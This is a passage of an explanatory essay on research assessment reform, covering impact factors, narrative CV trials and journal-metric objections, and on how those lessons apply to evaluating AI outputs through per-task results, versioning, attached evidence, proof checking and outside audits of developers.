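A 2019 study by McKiernan and colleagues gives a baseline from before the European agreement. It examined what North American universities' promotion documents said about the impact factor. Among the institutions that mentioned it, 87% supported its use in at least one document, 13% expressed caution, and none prohibited it. In 63% of cases, the documents linked it with quality.

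Some departments have gone much further than mentioning journal impact factors. *The evaluation of scholarship in academic promotion and tenure processes* quotes an academic whose department multiplied each person's papers by the journals' impact factors and based promotions partly on the result.

In June 2026 the European Commission published an independent study of the reform agreement, which had 921 signatories by early that year. The study examined 263 action plans and interviewed 15 signatories. ERA Portal Austria's *Study shows growing progress on research assessment reform across Europe* (2026) says the study found broad and growing engagement but uneven progress. According to SwissCore, most plans dealt specifically with recognising diverse contributions, but only about one in six gave details on avoiding rankings. Many institutions were waiting for national laws, ministries or funders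 to act first.

An action plan describes what an organisation intends to do. Leiden Madtrics warns that a signature alone doesn't show how seriously an organisation takes the reform. In a separate survey, a CoARA working group asked about actual criteria and found that publication counts, grant income and citation metrics still carried the most weight. Rodgers and Pattinson say that many researchers see a gap between their university's commitment to DORA and what their department does.

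Some researchers may not know that a reform exists. In a survey in Taiwan, *What indicators matter* (2018), only about 17% of respondents from the humanities and social sciences had heard of DORA. Awareness has probably grown since.

None of this evidence compares organisations that signed with similar ones that didn't, before and after signing, so it can't show whether signing changes decisions. It also can't show whether reformed committees choose better researchers, which would require following both the people they hired and those they turned down. In April 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, noted that there is little evidence on whether the new assessment methods work, and recommended that governments pay for pilots.

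### Trials of narrative CVs

Researchers at Cambridge University are running a randomised trial on real recruitments of postdoctoral scientists. Each applicant submits a standard CV and a narrative one. Panel members rank the applicants using one randomly assigned type of CV, then rank them again using both. *Rethinking Academic Recruitment* (Ciampi, 2025) reports interim totals of 16 recruitments, 184 applicants and 34 panel members.

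Most panel members thought the narrative CV made little difference. *The effects of Narrative CVs in postdoctoral recruitment*, by Ciampi, Ioppolo and colleagues, reports interviews from an earlier stage in which 11 said their ranking hadn't changed, three said it had changed a little, and three said it had changed.

The rankings suggest somewhat larger effects. *Development of a Bayesian Thurstonian Model for Analysing Ranking Data* (Tal Perry, 2025) assumes that each panel member perceives an applicant's skill with some error and ranks the applicants by what they perceive. The model uses many rankings to estimate the perceived skill. Applicants generally did better with the narrative CV. If everyone submits one, the format changes the shortlist only if it helps some applicants more than others. In the early results, women ranked lower with the narrative CV than with the standard one, and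 non-white applicants from the Global South showed no benefit.

These are interim results from one university and cover only scientific and technical posts. The effect on women may disappear with more data. The trial also measures who gets shortlisted, not how much panels care about journals, so a panel could change its ranking and still look up every journal on the list.

Funders have mostly evaluated these reforms by collecting opinions. FNR, Luxembourg's national research fund, introduced narrative CVs in 2021. By 2023, 64% of the applicants who answered its survey were satisfied, up from 48%, although three quarters said the narrative took longer to write. About 70% of reviewers checked applicants' claims online, mostly looking at publication records, education and career history. Reviewers who did this probably still saw journal names. FNR doesn't yet know whether the format affects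 funding decisions, and a research team is now studying 1,211 narrative CVs to find out.

Varga and Kaltenbrunner come closest to observing the habit of judging research by its journal. For their project at the Research on Research Institute, described in *Narratives*, they observed 12 grant panel meetings at three funders. Some reviewers resisted ignoring journal prestige and publication counts, while others began to question their usual idea of excellence. One reviewer argued against an applicant who "looked great on the numbers" because the narrative suggested a toxic workplace. How much such remarks counted depended on the panel, its chair and how the funder handled resistance.

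### Objections to dropping the journal

Reading every paper would take too long. If 200 people apply for a post with 15 papers each, and two committee members each spend an hour on every paper, they need 6,000 hours in total. They need 160 hours if each member spends 15 minutes on one paper per applicant, then reads three papers from each of the ten best applicants for an hour per paper. The OECD also suggests doing fewer assessments.

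But the quick first reading is noisy, so the weighting rule gives more weight to the journal's average. In a field where journals predict quality fairly well, a committee that ignores them at this stage will probably lose some good candidates. Thelwall told Times Higher Education, in *High REF scores linked to strong journal impact factors* (2023), that journal metrics can help when somebody has to evaluate large numbers of papers, though he opposes using them for single papers. A commenter on the article, who claimed to be a former research dean, said journal averages had predicted REF results with over 85% accuracy without anyone reading the papers. Nobody can check that figure, but averages do work better for whole departments than for individual papers.

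Even if the impact factor is accurate, reformers have a good argument against relying on it because of how it may affect research. Waltman and Traag's simulation showed that it can be more accurate than citations, but they still want a critical debate about its dominance, focused on its social consequences rather than its statistics. If relying on journals makes researchers choose safe topics or chase significant results, a committee might accept slightly worse individual decisions in return for better research overall.

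Assessors who can't see the journal's name may rely instead on the applicant's university or on personal connections. Researchers at obscure universities, who can stand out by publishing in a famous journal, would then lose that advantage. Narrative CVs leave the other cues in place. UKRI, the British public funder, says in its guidance on its own narrative CV, the *Résumé for Research and Innovation (R4RI)*, that reviewers see it without anonymisation. Ciampi and colleagues found that the format favoured applicants from a British or European background, partly because of their English. Committees could read papers with the names hidden, but a career history is hard to anonymise.

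Evaluators could replace journal metrics with each article's own citations, but authors can manipulate those too, and more easily. If an article in the invented journal has two citations and the author's friends add ten more, it becomes the fifth most cited of the journal's 100 articles, while the journal's impact factor rises only from 5.0 to 5.1. Prose can be manipulated too. *Generative AI can and should accelerate research evaluation reform* warns that a language model can make a modest contribution sound impressive, and proposes giving more weight to letters from people the applicant has mentored or worked with.

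Counting a paper's citations also keeps some of the journal's influence, because publishing in a high-impact journal raises the count. Traag, who measured that effect, still thinks removing journal metrics may ease the pressure to publish in famous journals.

Public comments from readers are another possible replacement, but Lorig, who wants to abolish journals, admits that few people write them. Only about 7% of the biology and medical preprints posted on two large servers in 2020 received any comment within roughly seven months. Lorig also sees a risk that a popularity score would replace the journal's brand.

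### Results by task, with their spread

The AI counterpart of Larivière and colleagues' proposal is to publish a model's results for each kind of task instead of one overall score. This works better for models than for journals. A reader who sees a journal's citation distribution doesn't know where a particular paper falls in it, but a user usually knows whether the task is fixing a bug or translating a contract, and can look up the model's results for that kind of task.

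It also matters how much a model's results vary between attempts at the same task. Suppose two models each succeed on 70% of attempts, but one has a 70% chance on every task, while the other always succeeds on 70% of tasks and always fails on the rest. If the user can test the results and makes three attempts at each task, the first model solves 97% of tasks and the second still solves 70%. Neither a single average nor a table of results by task would show this difference if each task had been tried only once, and the average would not show it even with repeated attempts.

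Breaking a success rate down by kind of task makes it less precise. With 1,000 test tasks, a success rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. If the tasks are split evenly into 20 kinds, each kind has 50 tasks, and a 70% rate has a margin of about 13 points. The Leiden Manifesto advises against false precision, so a developer should publish the number of tasks next to every rate.

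The OECD's criticism of university rankings also applies to model leaderboards, since commercial rankings often depend on data that outsiders can't examine. But unlike a student choosing a university, a company choosing a model can run its own test on a hundred of its tasks within days.

### Named versions

Research assessment has a modest precedent for naming versions. *eLife* assesses a particular version of a paper, and its ratings can change when the authors revise it. If *eLife* rated the evidence in the first version "incomplete", readers shouldn't assume the final version has the same weakness.

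AI needs this practice more, because developers can replace a model or redirect a question to another one without changing the product name. A useful record is attached to each output and lists the model that actually answered, its version, its settings and the software around it. Users can keep part of this record themselves, but only the provider can say which model handled a redirected question.

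### Judging outputs blind

DORA and the REF both ask evaluators to disregard a journal name they can see. The experiments with famous and unknown authors suggest that this is hard. With AI outputs, a team can remove the model's name. The main practical obstacle to assessing academics anonymously doesn't apply, because an AI output has no career history that the judge needs to see.

Blinding transfers well for this reason, but it doesn't suit every decision. Someone deciding whether to let an agent delete files needs to know which agent it is, because reading its plan won't show everything it might do.

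### Evidence attached to each output

*eLife* publishes its assessment with the paper, so later readers don't have to repeat the reviewers' work. An AI output can also come with evidence, such as tests for a program or references for a factual claim. This evidence has an advantage over an *eLife* assessment, because the recipient can often check it directly instead of trusting someone's opinion.

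Tests are useful only if they are likely to fail when the program is wrong. When a model writes both the program and its tests, the same misunderstanding of the task can end up in both, so the tests pass even though the program is wrong. Tests written by the user, or by a different model that sees only the task, are better evidence. Otherwise, passing tests may be like a narrative CV, an interested party's account that somebody still has to verify.

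References need checking too, since a source may not exist or may not support the claim. Suppose an answer has 20 references and two are faulty. A reader who checks five at random has a 45% chance of finding at least one faulty reference, and one who checks ten has a 76% chance. Attached sources still save time, because opening a link is faster than searching for the fact.

The table shows what different kinds of evidence leave unsettled.

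| Evidence | What the recipient can check | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | The program behaves correctly in the tested cases | Other cases, and whether the tests match the task |
| References | The source exists and supports the claim | Whether the source is right, and what the answer left out |
| Record of the agent's actions | Which commands it ran and which files it changed | Whether the result is any good |
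| Machine-checked proof | Every step follows from the axioms | Whether the formal statement says what people meant |

### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematics shows how far such evidence can replace a reputation. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. The proof relied on long computer calculations. Referees for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's most prestigious journals, worked on it for years and reported that they were 99% certain it was right but couldn't check everything. The journal published it anyway. Hales and a large group of colleagues then rewrote the whole argument in a formal language, and in 2014 a computer finished checking it. After that, mathematicians didn't need to rely on Hales's reputation or the journal's to know that the proof was correct.

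In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes the theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The check does not depend on how the author found the proof, so even a very unreliable model can be a useful source of proofs.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at proving a theorem and only one is valid. An LLM judge that passes every valid proof and 1% of invalid ones would pass about 11 attempts, so a proof that passed would have about a 9% chance of being valid. With a stronger model whose attempts are valid half the time, a proof that passed the same judge would have a 99% chance. So the source matters a great deal when the checker makes occasional mistakes. If the checker is a proof assistant's kernel that never passes an invalid proof, the chance is 100% for both models.

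People still have to read the formal statement and its definitions, and check for extra axioms and unfinished steps, which Lean can list. This is much less work than reading the proof, because a one-page statement may have a proof thousands of pages long. The kernel can't determine whether the theorem is interesting or who deserves credit for the ideas.

The method carries over to software if somebody can write down exactly what a program must do. It doesn't help with essays or business advice, where nobody can precisely define a correct result.

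### Outside audits

Users can't examine a developer's unreleased models or internal safety tests, so some governments now want outsiders to do it. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the White House said on December 3, 2026, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The commitments are voluntary, and the companies will have to choose their auditors a month before minimum standards for internal controls are due on January 31, 2027.

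According to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois's new law is the first in the United States to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits don't begin until 2028.

Research assessment offers fewer lessons here. CoARA's signatories publish plans and review their own practices, and the Commission's study shows that practice can lag far behind such commitments. A company's promise to hire an auditor by a deadline is similar. It will be informative once the auditor has reported what it examined and what the company withheld.

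An audit also checks the source rather than each item it produces. It may show that a developer tests its models properly before release, much as an inspection of a journal might show that every paper had two referees. That makes the developer's own figures more credible, so a user can give the model's track record somewhat more weight, but the user still can't tell from the audit whether a particular answer is right.

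The reliability of an audit depends heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied this in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Factories there normally picked and paid the firms that measured their pollution, and these auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some measurements repeated. The auditors' reports became far more truthful, and the factories polluted less. Under the White House commitments, the AI companies hire their own auditors, which is closer to the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.
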